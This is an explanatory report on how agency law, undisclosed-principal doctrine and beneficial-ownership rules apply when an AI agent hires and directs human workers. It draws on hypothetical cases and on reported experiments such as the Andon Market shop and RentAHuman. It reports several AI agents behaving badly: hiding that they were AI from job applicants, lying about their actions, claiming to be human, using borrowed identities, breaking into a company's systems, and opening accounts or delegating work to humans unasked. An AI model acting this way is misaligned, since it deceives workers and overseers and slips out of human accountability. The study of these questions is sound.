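# How agency law and beneficial ownership rules handle an AI as the hidden principal

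## What is a hidden principal, and how could an AI be one?

In law, a principal is a person on whose behalf and under whose control someone else, the agent, acts. The outsider with whom the agent deals is the third party. A principal is hidden when the third party does not know who the principal is, or does not know that there is one. This is usually lawful. For example, a collector who fears that her name would push up the price of a painting may send a friend to buy it. Judges in England, the United States and other common-law countries settled long ago who can sue whom in such cases.

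A person may now work for an AI agent without knowing it, and the people she deals with may not know either. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or a payment card, and it can use those tools to hire people and tell them what to do. Whether existing law would reveal the software's role, and lead anyone to a human behind it, depends on several bodies of rules that lawmakers and judges developed for other purposes.

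### The storage unit

Suppose a freelance worker finds a client, Harbour Goods, through an online work platform. Her contact there is a manager she has never met, an AI agent that interviews her by text message, sets her small tasks and pays her every Friday. In the third week, the manager asks her to rent a storage unit near her home and put some boxes of stock in it. She signs the rental agreement in her own name and pays the deposit with money the manager sent her. She does not mention Harbour Goods to the landlord, because the landlord does not ask.

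Once a user gives an AI agent a card number or the login to an account on a platform such as Fiverr or Upwork, the agent can message workers, fill in forms and make the final payment, as Krook explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). Krook is mainly concerned with crime, but the chain from user to AI to worker is the same when every task is lawful.

Everything that the worker and the landlord see is compatible with at least three quite different businesses.

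| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded the business? | An identified firm | A human, who also funded it | No human knowingly set up the account or company |
| Who controls it? | The firm, which lets an AI agent hire and direct workers | The AI agent; the founder no longer follows or steers what it does | The AI agent |
| Who benefits? | The firm and its owners | The founder, at least on paper | Unclear; the money may simply stay in the account |
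| Who knows? | The firm knows; the workers do not | The founder knows of the business, but not of the worker or the unit | Possibly nobody |

Case A is the ordinary one. The firm has an address and a bank account, and its staff could switch the AI agent off immediately, but they have not told the workers about it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists business uses such as running whole sales pipelines and interviewing customers for feedback. Hiring freelancers would be a small extension of these uses.

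Case B may look much the same at first. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who assigns market research to one AI agent, a product prototype to another and investor forecasts to a third, instead of hiring a team. After the founder's first instructions, the agents act without human oversight, and Kolt presents this as already happening. Kolt's founder reads the results, but the founder in Case B has stopped reading them and could not tell a caller whether the business rents a storage unit.

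The evidence for Case C is thinner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes one route to it, in which an AI agent can create further AI agents with no registration and no record of the authority under which each one acts, so the responsible person may not know that a given one exists. A thought experiment in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests another. A firm called Parent programs "Orphan AI" to find gaps among existing patents, file for new ones and license them, and the system later becomes separated from Parent in a way Parent may have been unable to foresee. Neither work shows an AI agent running a business today that no human set up. Case C's condition is "no human knowingly", which is weaker than "no human", so the account may well carry a real person's name, such as that of a user whose AI agent opened it unasked.

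### Who acts for whom

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American judge-made law that courts often draw on, agency requires both sides to assent to the agent's acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The worker seems to be an agent, since she agreed to rent the unit for her client and to follow instructions, and the landlord is the third party. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, gives an example in which the agent acts for the landlord instead. The manager of an apartment building accepts a student as a tenant, acting as the owner's agent.

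Someone who benefits from another's work but has no right to control it is not a principal. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a lawsuit over an email that accused a woman of owning looted paintings. A company had paid $8,000 to sponsor the website that published the email. The judges disagreed about other parts of the case, but all held that the sponsor was not liable for the website operator's actions because it had no right to control him, whatever it hoped to gain. Who profits from Harbour Goods and who can give it orders are therefore separate questions.

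The principal's control can be loose, though. According to Kleinberger's textbook, the right to set the goal is enough, and control need not be total or continuous. A founder who has merely stopped paying attention, as in Case B, has not obviously given up that right. The textbook also gives the example of a foreman who directs a construction crew in great detail but is not its principal, because the crew agreed to work for the construction company. In Case A, the AI agent is roughly in the foreman's position, and the firm is in the construction company's. In Case C, it is hard to find anyone who agreed that the worker should act for them.

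Lawyers also sort principals by what the third party knows. Open Casebook's teaching text *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) classifies them by whether the third party knows that the agent is acting for someone else and, if so, for whom. If the worker tells the landlord that she is renting for Harbour Goods, a real firm, the principal is disclosed. If she says only that the unit is for a client, the principal is unidentified. Like the landlord in that case, Pip in *Great Expectations* spends much of the novel knowing that the lawyer Jaggers gives him money on behalf of a benefactor, but not who the benefactor is. If the worker doesn't mention a client, the principal is undisclosed. The Hong Kong Estate Agents Authority's *Undisclosed principals* states that "[i]n the eyes of the third party, the agent is the principal".

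This matters because, as Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, anyone entering a contract has to judge whether the other side can perform it, and a landlord who knows only about the worker can judge only her. The rules on undisclosed principals therefore let him hold her liable for the rent. Desai and Riedl defend this partly by arguing that an agent is best placed to tell the third party about the principal, and that liability gives her a reason to do so.

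The storage unit example is a difficult case for that argument because the worker never learned that her manager was not human. She could tell the landlord everything she believes, in good faith, and he would still wrongly believe that her manager was human.

### Principal in practice, principal in law

Most legal writing on AI agents treats a human as the principal and the AI as the agent. Kolt, for example, begins with a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. In the storage-unit example, by contrast, a human works for the AI agent, which sets her tasks and pays her. "Principal" here describes the AI's practical role.

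One obstacle to the law accepting an AI as a principal is that only a legal person can be a principal or an agent. A legal person is a human, or an entity such as a company, that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, counts governments as legal persons but not computer programs. On this account, a program is an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

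DeMott made the comparison in about 2006, thinking of programs that entered into transactions within limits someone had coded beforehand. It still fits Case A well, because the firm is plainly the user. It fits Case B if a founder who no longer checks on the software still counts as "using" it. Case C is harder to fit, because an instrument needs a user and there may be no one who would see themselves as one.

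### From the landlord to the owner

Suppose the rent stops coming, and the landlord, or a police officer he calls, tries to find out who is behind the unit. The landlord has the worker's name. Agency law determines what he can claim from her and from anyone she was acting for. She can offer a few weeks of messages, a manager's name, and a client profile on the platform. If anyone had a duty to tell her that she was dealing with an AI, the notice should have been in those messages.

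The platform's staff can look up who opened the client's account and how the client pays. The payments lead to an account at a financial firm, which should have a file on the account holder. Financial firms establish who their customers are through "know your customer" (KYC) checks. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), these checks are meant to tie financial transactions to identifiable persons, which helps to detect money laundering and fraud.

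If the customer in the file is a company, the officer checks the company register for the names of its directors and, in many countries, its shareholders. Some of those people may be nominees, who hold a post, shares or an account in their own name for someone else. A nominee director can be a real, correctly named person who has no idea what the company does. Many governments therefore also require companies to name their beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if someone else is listed as its shareholder. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes the beneficial owner as a "flesh-and-blood human being", though statutes define the term more precisely.

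Police, tax offices and banks consult registers of beneficial owners, and in some countries journalists can too. U4 reports a British case in which a register helped investigators identify a human owner who had given his own name. The National Crime Agency had a consignment of smuggled glass eels bound for Hong Kong and the name of its recipient. Investigators linked that name to a company, and the register showed that the trafficker owned 80 per cent of it. He was convicted over a trade worth an alleged £53 million.

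The software also leaves a trail, but not in any of these offices. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the evidence connecting an AI agent to its operator is split between parties. An outsider sees what the agent did. The vendor that supplies the AI has detailed logs tied to a customer's account, but it can't efficiently use an outsider's report to find the right session among the many running at once. When an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor. The link emerged only when two separate investigations converged. A landlord with only a suspicion and a padlocked unit would have much less evidence to start from.

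### Two hidden facts

The worker doesn't know that an AI gives her instructions, or which human or firm is behind it. These two facts are easy to confuse, but a rule can reveal one without the other. A law might require every message from the manager to open with a notice that an AI wrote it. The worker would then know that an AI was instructing her, but still not know who was behind Harbour Goods. In Case A, the reverse can happen. The officer finds the firm within the hour, and its owners and directors are all correctly on file, but none of the documents the officer reads along the way shows that an AI agent hires the staff.

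Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, treat both facts as matters of honesty. In their view, an honest AI agent would have to disclose truthfully that it is an AI and whom it represents. They found that developers who trained models to be honest had not yet included this kind of disclosure in the training. Their restaurant example shows why an agent needs to say whom it represents. The owner may want to keep out bots that book tables to resell them, but still welcome a booking from a regular customer's AI agent. The customer's name would help the owner tell the two apart, but an "AI" label would not.

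Arbel and colleagues call tying an AI's acts to a human "thin" identity and liken it to know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It establishes only the second fact. They expect even honest people to resist it, because anyone who uses an AI agent runs some risk of liability for what it does, and so has a mild reason to prefer that its acts be hard to trace. The founder in Case B could be hidden without that motive, since neglect hides a person about as well as deliberate concealment.

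In Case C, there may be no satisfactory answer for the second fact. An officer who traced the accounts to the end might find someone who had once given an AI agent a login and had never heard of Harbour Goods.

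## Have AI systems already directed human workers without saying so?

Yes, this has happened at least once. In 2026 an AI agent hired the staff of a shop in San Francisco and did not always tell applicants it was an AI. The company behind the experiment has discussed it openly. Other evidence is less complete and comes from a few similar experiments and a study of an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people. The study shows that software posted many of the jobs there, but not that an AI decided to post them.

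### Luna and the job applicants

Andon Market sells books, candles, prints and games in the Cow Hollow district of San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI agents run real businesses, opened it on 1 April 2026, according to the news site Pirate Wires. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and internet access. Andon Labs told Luna to open a shop there and run it at a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired people. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. In its launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs wrote that Luna could "do whatever it wanted"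 with the space.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Some received an offer after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. The Next Web reports that Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked. Luna said that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role".

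A language model's explanation of its own behaviour may not be the true cause of that behaviour, but this explanation describes an incentive that any employer in the same position would have. It also implies that applicants would care, because a fact that might put good candidates off matters to their decision. Whatever the law required of Luna's deployer at that point, answering on request helps only the applicants who already suspect something.

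What an AI tells people about its identity also has to be true. In Project Vend, an earlier experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic, an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The humans behind Andon Market were much easier to find than those behind Harbour Goods would be. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that Andon Labs founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson signed the lease. They presumably signed for the company, since The Next Web and Blooloop both give Andon Labs as the tenant. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. In its launch post, Andon Labs added "For now" to its statement that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone."

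The shop's publicity is less accurate than its paperwork about who owns it. On its website, Andon Market calls itself San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique", above a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Luna can't own a shop because it is not a legal person. A customer who believed the website would know that an AI ran the shop but would be wrong about who is legally responsible for it.

This is Case A, except that Luna's employees almost certainly realized an AI was in charge once they started work, whereas the workers in Case A never do. Customers order by picking up a blue telephone in the shop and talking to Luna. The concealment affected recruitment, when applicants were deciding whether they wanted the job.

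### Who dismissed the worker?

If Andon Labs had stopped following what Luna did, the shop would be closer to Case B. Some of what the company has published supports that reading. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post written in Luna's voice, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day on suppliers, prices, orders and staff schedules, most of them without human input. In the post, Luna refers a problem to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

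A dismissal in August 2026 shows more clearly who was in control. Andon Labs announced it as the "first time (that we know of)" that an AI boss had fired a human employee. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, presented it as an early glimpse of what having an AI boss could look like.

The worker had come in late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Staff at Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Even then, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first proposed a formal warning. It agreed to a dismissal after a staff member told it about the earlier warnings and prompted it further. Humans at the company then reviewed the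 recommendation and carried it out.

So Andon Labs dismissed the worker, in law and largely in practice. Petersson concluded that a human boss "would probably fire them much sooner". The Next Web argues that every important decision in the shop has so far followed a human prompt. That may understate Luna's role in hiring, since it seems to have picked the people itself, but the founders were watching and stepped in, which rules out Case B.

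Luna did control small decisions, however. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's psychiatry department tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card or an online payment because no one had authorised the staff to accept them. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase with Luna by email. Such an employee takes her daily instructions from the software but has her contract with the company, much like the construction crew and its foreman in Kleinberger's example.

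Second-hand records of the shop need careful reading. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the AI fired the worker and does not mention the human review. An earlier entry, the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), records that Luna lied about its actions in the shop and surveilled employees. If that is right, staff could not rely on Luna's answers to learn what was going on.

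### A café in Stockholm, and Cass

Andon Labs repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm and an AI agent called Mona. The company told Euronews (2026) that Mona obtained the permits, designed the menu and found the suppliers. Mona also advertised for baristas on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed them by phone and chose whom to hire. According to Fortune, Petersson describes the café as having no human "decision-makers".

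Human staff can make the AI harder for customers to notice. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs pointed to the baristas and said "you don't see it's AI when you're here". The baristas themselves plainly knew, because they displayed Mona's stranger purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to the company's account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona had ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

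The café has an identified company behind it, as in Case A. Whether it also matches Case A on secrecy depends on what Mona told applicants over the phone. If Mona told them it was an AI, the café is an ordinary employer that uses unusual management software.

*An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, November 2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which the British mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry tested an autonomous AI agent called Cass. The trade magazine's summary lists "borrowed identities" among the problems. That phrase could mean anything from using an account with its owner's permission to posing as someone who knew nothing about it. If the owner gave permission, Cass would be close to Case A, with Fry as the known human behind it. If the account was in the name of an unwitting stranger, the experiment would share one feature of Case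 C, even though its organiser was publicly known.

### A marketplace for hiring humans

Each of these experiments had an organiser who wanted publicity. RentAHuman, an online marketplace launched in February 2026, is better evidence of what happens when nobody is staging a demonstration. AI agents and people can both post paid tasks for humans there, and the site holds the payment until the client approves the work.

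In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report what they call the first empirical measurement of such a marketplace. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 publicly visible, active job posts on RentAHuman. The opening characters of each poster's identifier show how the post reached the platform. The server assigns these characters based on how the poster logged in, so posters cannot choose them.

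| How the post arrived | Job posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through the website | 204 | 67.3% |
| Through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests directly | 52 | 17.2% |
| Through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools | 47 | 15.5% |

Mehta and Deshkumar call the API and MCP routes programmatic channels. Together they account for 99 posts, or 32.7 per cent.

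Each post also carries a label for the type of poster. The label was "human" on 300 of the 303 posts, including, according to the study, all 99 from programmatic channels. (The study is slightly inconsistent here, since it lists an account named "OmegaAI Bot" among the busiest programmatic posters but elsewhere gives that account's type as "other".) Either way, the label doesn't help a worker tell whether her client is an AI agent. She knows only that it could be, because the site openly invites AI agents to hire people.

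The 32.7 per cent figure can include jobs that did not come from an AI, because a person can write a short script that sends posts through the API. A person may also be using an MCP connection and approving each step. To see how much was automatic, Mehta and Deshkumar looked at timing, wording and where the results went. Among programmatic posts, 42 per cent followed the previous one within a minute, against 17 per cent on the website. The busiest MCP account published 20 posts, typically 28 seconds apart. Many posts reused near-identical titles, and some included instructions to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could reach.

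The three signs are good evidence that the posts were automated, since it is hard to believe that someone typed them all by hand. They are much weaker evidence of an AI acting alone, because a simple script can also post every 28 seconds, and an AI agent that does so may be following a human's detailed plan.

The count can also miss some programmatic posts. Software can operate an ordinary web browser as a person would, and the platform would then record its posts as coming from the website. The true share of programmatic posts is therefore at least 32.7 per cent. The share of jobs that an AI decided to create could be higher or lower than that, and the study does not estimate it.

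### How much work was there?

The 99 programmatic posts came from 28 identifiers, and the five busiest accounted for 49 of them. The programmatic share was highest around the launch and later fell to 24.3 per cent, so early enthusiasts may have inflated it.

Few of the advertised places were filled. The 303 posts offered 12,049 places for workers, because one post can ask for hundreds of people to do the same small task. By one count in the study, workers had filled 295 of those places, or about 2.4 per cent, but a breakdown by channel puts the share below 1 per cent. Of the 37 posts marked as completed, 35 showed no worker. One of the researchers tried a task that involved following an Instagram page and sending in a screenshot, but nobody accepted his application or paid him. Some people may therefore have followed a program's instructions without being counted as hired.

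Some of the tasks were abusive. Two coders who read every post independently agreed closely on which ones raised security concerns. They sorted these into six kinds:

- creating accounts for fraudulent use
- standing in for someone else
- gathering information about places or people
- faking social media engagement
- getting around login checks
- abusing referral schemes

The six groups contain 35 posts, although Mehta and Deshkumar count 51 abusive posts in their test of some simple screening rules. They found direct evidence of humans using automation for abusive purposes. They describe their evidence of AI agents pursuing aims their users had not approved as only suggestive.

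RentAHuman's reported registrations have since grown. The company reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, about 45 for every place on offer in the study. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles listing over 100 countries and says clients can let an AI agent choose the worker. A profile takes little effort to create, and its owner may never have received a task. The growth shows how many people are willing to register on such a site, but it is very weak evidence of how many take instructions from an AI, on RentAHuman or anywhere else.

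### Is any of these a confirmed Case C?

Luna, Mona and Cass are not hidden AI principals, because the people who set them up are known. Less is known about who set up the programmatic accounts on RentAHuman, and a few of those look like possible hidden AI principals.

One account, which used the names "Cursor Agent" and "User", posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a coding assistant could hand parts of its work to humans like this without the developer knowing. This would be Case C if the assistant had opened the account unasked, and closer to Case B if the developer had connected the assistant to the marketplace and then stopped paying attention. In either case, a worker would see the same text under the label "human".

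Another MCP account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, giving detailed measurements and writing "I need a body". The listing drew 31 applications. A third account, called "Clawdia", wanted someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that a human had reviewed that request, but acknowledge they cannot rule out a human operator behind the MCP accounts. The line "I need a body" is weak evidence that no human was involved, since a person could have written it as a joke or told an AI to write it.

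Workers also couldn't tell much from the account names about who they were dealing with. The busiest MCP account appeared at different times as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". A worker who saw "Claude" might have guessed that she was dealing with an AI, but she would not have known whose it was.

To confirm a Case C, an investigator would need the platform's login and payment records and would have to establish that nobody had knowingly set up the account. Mehta and Deshkumar worked from public posts, which cannot establish this because someone deliberately hiding behind an AI agent could leave exactly the same posts as an AI agent with nobody behind it.

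## What does the law of undisclosed principals do when an AI gives the instructions?

When an agent makes a contract in her own name while secretly acting for someone else, the contract binds them both. Suppose an AI instructs a worker to rent a property from a landlord in her own name. The AI can't be bound by the lease because it is not a legal person, so a court would look for whoever was using it. If there is nobody, the worker owes the rent alone and may have no one to claim her pay from. The landlord has someone to sue for the rent either way, but the doctrine doesn't require anyone to tell him that an AI sent his tenant.

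### How the doctrine works

The usual English statement of the rules comes from an insurance dispute over a shipwreck. In 1983 a typhoon capsized the *Barquentine Osprey* off Hong Kong, and the representatives of two crew members won $242,000 from the employer, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Siu Yin Kwan and another v. Eastern Insurance Co. Ltd*. The policy named a different company, which had signed the proposal form without mentioning that it was acting for anyone. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard Hong Kong's final appeals, held that the employer could still rely on the policy.

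Lord Lloyd summarised the doctrine in five propositions, and the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, in *Berge Bulk Shipping PTE Ltd v Taumata Plantations Limited & Ors* (2025), still worked from them:

1. An undisclosed principal can sue and be sued on a contract that the agent made for him within her actual authority.
2. The agent must intend to act for the principal when she makes the contract.
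3. The agent can sue and be sued on it too.
4. Any defence that the third party has against the agent also works against the principal.
5. The contract or its circumstances may show that the agent is the only principal, which shuts the hidden one out.

Actual authority is authority the principal gave the agent, expressly or by implication. A principal may also be bound because he made it look as if he had given authority. Dempster (2022) points out in *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine* that this can't apply here, because the landlord can't say he knew of no principal and also claim he was misled about the powers of someone's agent.

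American law has the same basic structure. Under section 6.03 of the Restatement, the worker, the landlord and the hidden principal are all parties to the contract unless its terms exclude the principal. Section 6.02 has a similar rule for an unidentified principal, except that the worker and the landlord can agree that the worker is not a party.

Some differences between the two systems would matter to the landlord. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a hidden principal can't rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than the landlord would reasonably have expected had he known about the principal. English law generally holds the landlord to the authority the agent actually had. The Restatement also lets a hidden principal ratify, or approve afterwards, a contract the agent had no authority to make, but English law does not, as the High Court of England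 and Wales confirmed in *MSH Ltd v HCS Ltd* (2025).

The worker is personally liable because she signed in her own name and the landlord thought he was contracting only with her. He had no duty to ask whether she was acting for someone else, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Family Food Court (a firm) v Seah Boon Lock and Another* (2008). If she had told him she was signing for a named, real firm that had authorised her, the contract would normally have been between the landlord and the firm alone.

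### When can the landlord get out of the contract?

A landlord who discovers a hidden principal cannot normally cancel. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rocky Mountain Exploration, Inc. v. Davis Graham & Stubbs LLP* (2018) shows how much secrecy the rules allow. Tracker wanted to buy Rocky Mountain's share of some oil and gas leases in North Dakota. The two companies had fallen out, and Tracker arranged for another company, Lario, to buy the share and pass on three-quarters of it. Tracker's lawyers drafted many of the documents and removed metadata that might have identified their client. The two sales closed on the same day in separate conference rooms at the lawyers' offices. Tracker then resold its interests for a substantial profit.

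Rocky Mountain sued the lawyers and lost, with two justices dissenting. Under section 6.11(4) of the Restatement, a third party can cancel the contract only if the agent falsely represented that she was not acting for a principal, and she or the principal had notice that the third party would not have dealt with the principal. Saying nothing is not a false representation. The majority also noted that the contract mentioned Lario's "other investors or partners", which made Tracker an unidentified principal, so the rule did not apply.

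If the landlord asks whether the storage unit is only for the worker and she says yes, he has met the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because it concerns the principal. In Case A the principal is the firm, and the landlord probably has no objection to renting to it. He might object to a tenant managed by an AI, but the AI is not the principal. So the special rule for hidden principals would help him little, though he could still argue under the general law of misrepresentation that he had relied on a false answer.

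English judges have sometimes refused to enforce a contract because the principal's identity mattered. In *Said v Butt* (1920), which legalguide.ie's *Principal & Third Party* summarises, Said was in a dispute with a theatre's managing director, and the theatre had twice refused to sell him a ticket. He got someone else to buy one, but the staff turned him away at the door. His claim failed because the "personal element" was too strong for a hidden principal to enforce the contract. Six years later, in *Dyster v Randall*, the court enforced a sale of land to a buyer the seller would never knowingly have dealt with, because the buyer's identity was not material to the bargain. A contract for a storage unit is much more like the land sale than the theatre ticket.

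A landlord who cares whom his tenant is acting for can ask her, or he can insist on a term that only the named parties have rights and liabilities under the contract. Dempster notes that courts have also excluded hidden principals where the contract described the agent as the "owner" or "proprietor". But excluding the hidden principal also prevents the landlord from suing that principal for the rent.

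### Why do judges tolerate the secrecy?

Keeping the principal hidden can be useful. The Colorado Supreme Court gave the example of a developer who needs to buy several neighbouring plots. If the owners find out, the last ones to sell can demand far more than the market price. The court also relied on a comment in the Restatement that most people decide whether to make a contract based on the price, the other terms and how likely the other side is to perform. On this view, a seller who wants to cancel after learning the buyer's name often just wishes he had charged more.

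Rasmusen (2004) argues on economic grounds that agency law can decide which bargains bind a principal by asking who could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost, and that this helps explain the rule on undisclosed principals. This reasoning applies easily to a firm that chooses and instructs its own agents. A founder who has stopped watching the software could still have prevented the loss easily by setting a spending limit or turning it off.

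The doctrine is still hard to reconcile with the rest of contract law, which normally requires each side to show that it intends to deal with the other. Lord Sumption, a former justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote that the doctrine survives "on account of its antiquity rather than its coherence". Tan Cheng Han, a law professor who also argued the food-stall appeal in Singapore, has suggested that a business person implicitly agrees to deal with both the agent and her principal, if she has one. Dempster replies that this covers only the third party's intention, since the hidden principal has shown the third party none. He traces the doctrine to merchants' customs, which judges probably adopted in the 17th or 18th century, and thinks courts should accept it as an exception.

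The UK Supreme Court declined to extend the undisclosed principal doctrine in 2018. According to UKSC Blog's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Ltd & Ors* (2018), a bank gave a credit reference without knowing that it was for a casino, the undisclosed principal. The court held that the bank owed the casino no duty of care, because a contract with an undisclosed principal is a legal construct and creates no factual relationship between the principal and the other party. So the doctrine allocates rights and debts under a contract that already exists. It imposes no general duty to reveal a principal beforehand, let alone what kind of manager the principal uses.

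The argument from indifference works best when every possible principal is someone the landlord could sue. He may not care whether his tenant is a freelancer or the firm she works for, but he has more reason to care if it could be an unattended program.

### Can an AI be the principal?

An AI can't be an undisclosed principal, at least under the present law of agency, because it is not a legal person. For the same reason it can't be an agent in law, and Kleinberger's textbook adds that this is so "even when serving an intermediary function".

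An individual has the capacity to be a principal if she could have made the contract in person. For anything else, the American Law Institute refers to the law that governs the entity. A legislature could therefore make an AI system a possible principal by giving it legal capacity. Company law determines whether a company could already serve as an AI's legal form.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even if no human was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without human review, and it is not an agent in law. The federal E-Sign Act (2000) has a similar rule, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The uniform act's drafters called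 the program a tool of the person who uses it, but they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts to deal with that.

In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The landlord knew nothing about any AI, so this exception is unlikely to hurt him.

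None of these rules gives the AI manager a legal role. Its message asking the worker to rent a unit counts as a message from whoever uses the AI, just as a letter counts as a message from its sender. The worker is also not a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the job, because an AI can't be the agent who appoints her.

### What if there is no principal?

Suppose the worker had signed the rental agreement "for Harbour Goods", and Harbour Goods turned out to be a name an AI agent had made up. Under section 6.04 of the Restatement, a person who signs for a principal that does not exist or lacks the capacity to contract becomes a party to the contract herself if she knows or has reason to know this, unless the third party agrees otherwise.

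The worker had no obvious reason to know. She had seen a client profile, talked to a manager and received her pay every Friday. Her ignorance might keep her from becoming a party to the rental agreement, but she might still have to pay. As Riedl and Desai explain, a person who acts as an agent is taken to promise that she has the authority she claims, and the third party can sue her if she doesn't have it. Under the English cases that legalguide.ie reproduces, she is liable even if she sincerely believed she had that authority.

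So naming Harbour Goods would protect her only if there were a real person behind the name. In the original example she signed in her own name and mentioned no one else, so the landlord would not need any of these rules.

### Who owes the rent?

The table gives the likely results for the rent and the worker's pay. If the firm or the founder trades through a company, "firm" and "founder" mean that company.

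| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the landlord the rent? | The worker and the firm | The worker, and probably the founder | The worker |
| Who owes the worker her pay? | The firm | Probably the founder | Possibly nobody |
| What is hardest to prove? | That she rented the unit for the firm | That the AI agent's instruction counts as the founder's | That anyone used the AI agent for this purpose |

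In Case A the landlord can sue the worker because she signed the contract. To hold the firm liable, he has to show that she was its agent when she signed. English judges presume that a person named in a contract is acting for herself. The landlord can rebut that presumption on the ordinary civil standard, by showing that she was more likely than not the firm's agent. But if he relies on conduct alone, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales requires conduct that makes sense only if she was an agent.

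Proving that someone is a hidden principal is not easy, even where the alleged principal got most of the benefit. In *Berge Bulk*, the owner of two ships tried to sue three New Zealand forestry companies as the hidden principals of an insolvent company that had chartered the ships. Over five years the charterer had arranged 873 voyages, and 555 of them carried the forestry companies' logs. The judges still found no good arguable case. A 2005 letter showed that the charterer's group had presented the charterer to the forestry companies as a business that would bear the risks of chartering itself.

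Informal evidence can be enough to prove that a hidden principal exists, though. In *MSH*, a trader had bought a cargo of Colombian nut coke, a solid fuel, in its own name, and another company claimed to be the trader's hidden principal. The two companies had no written agency agreement and mostly communicated by phone and WhatsApp. The High Court of England and Wales looked at their earlier invoices, which were for a "share of proceeds" rather than the price of goods, and at the trader's lack of credit to pay for such a cargo. The judge concluded that the trader had probably obtained approval before committing to the deal. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds trading house was undisclosed principal under commodities contract* reports that the seller's challenge failed.

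The worker has better evidence than that, because she has a message telling her to rent the unit and the deposit came from her client. To avoid liability, a firm would have to argue that its own AI agent was not acting on its behalf.

In Case B that argument is less absurd. A worker has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to act. The founder only started the software that communicated with her. If the AI agent is his instrument, its messages are his, and the worker had authority to rent the unit even though he has never heard of her. But if the agent is more than an instrument, nobody with legal capacity asked her to do anything.

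A court would probably hold the founder responsible. Under English law, whether people are principal and agent depends on what their words and conduct amounted to, so they can enter that relationship without recognising it. The founder funded a business, gave an AI agent the means to hire people and left it running. Renting space for stock is ordinary for such a business. If the AI agent had gone far outside the business, for example by having the worker rent a racehorse, the founder would have a much better defence.

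Even after a founder's death, the worker could go on making contracts for the founder in good faith while the software kept paying her. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an individual principal's death ends the agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. If the principal was instead a company that no longer exists, the agent's authority ends whether or not she knows, unless another law provides otherwise.

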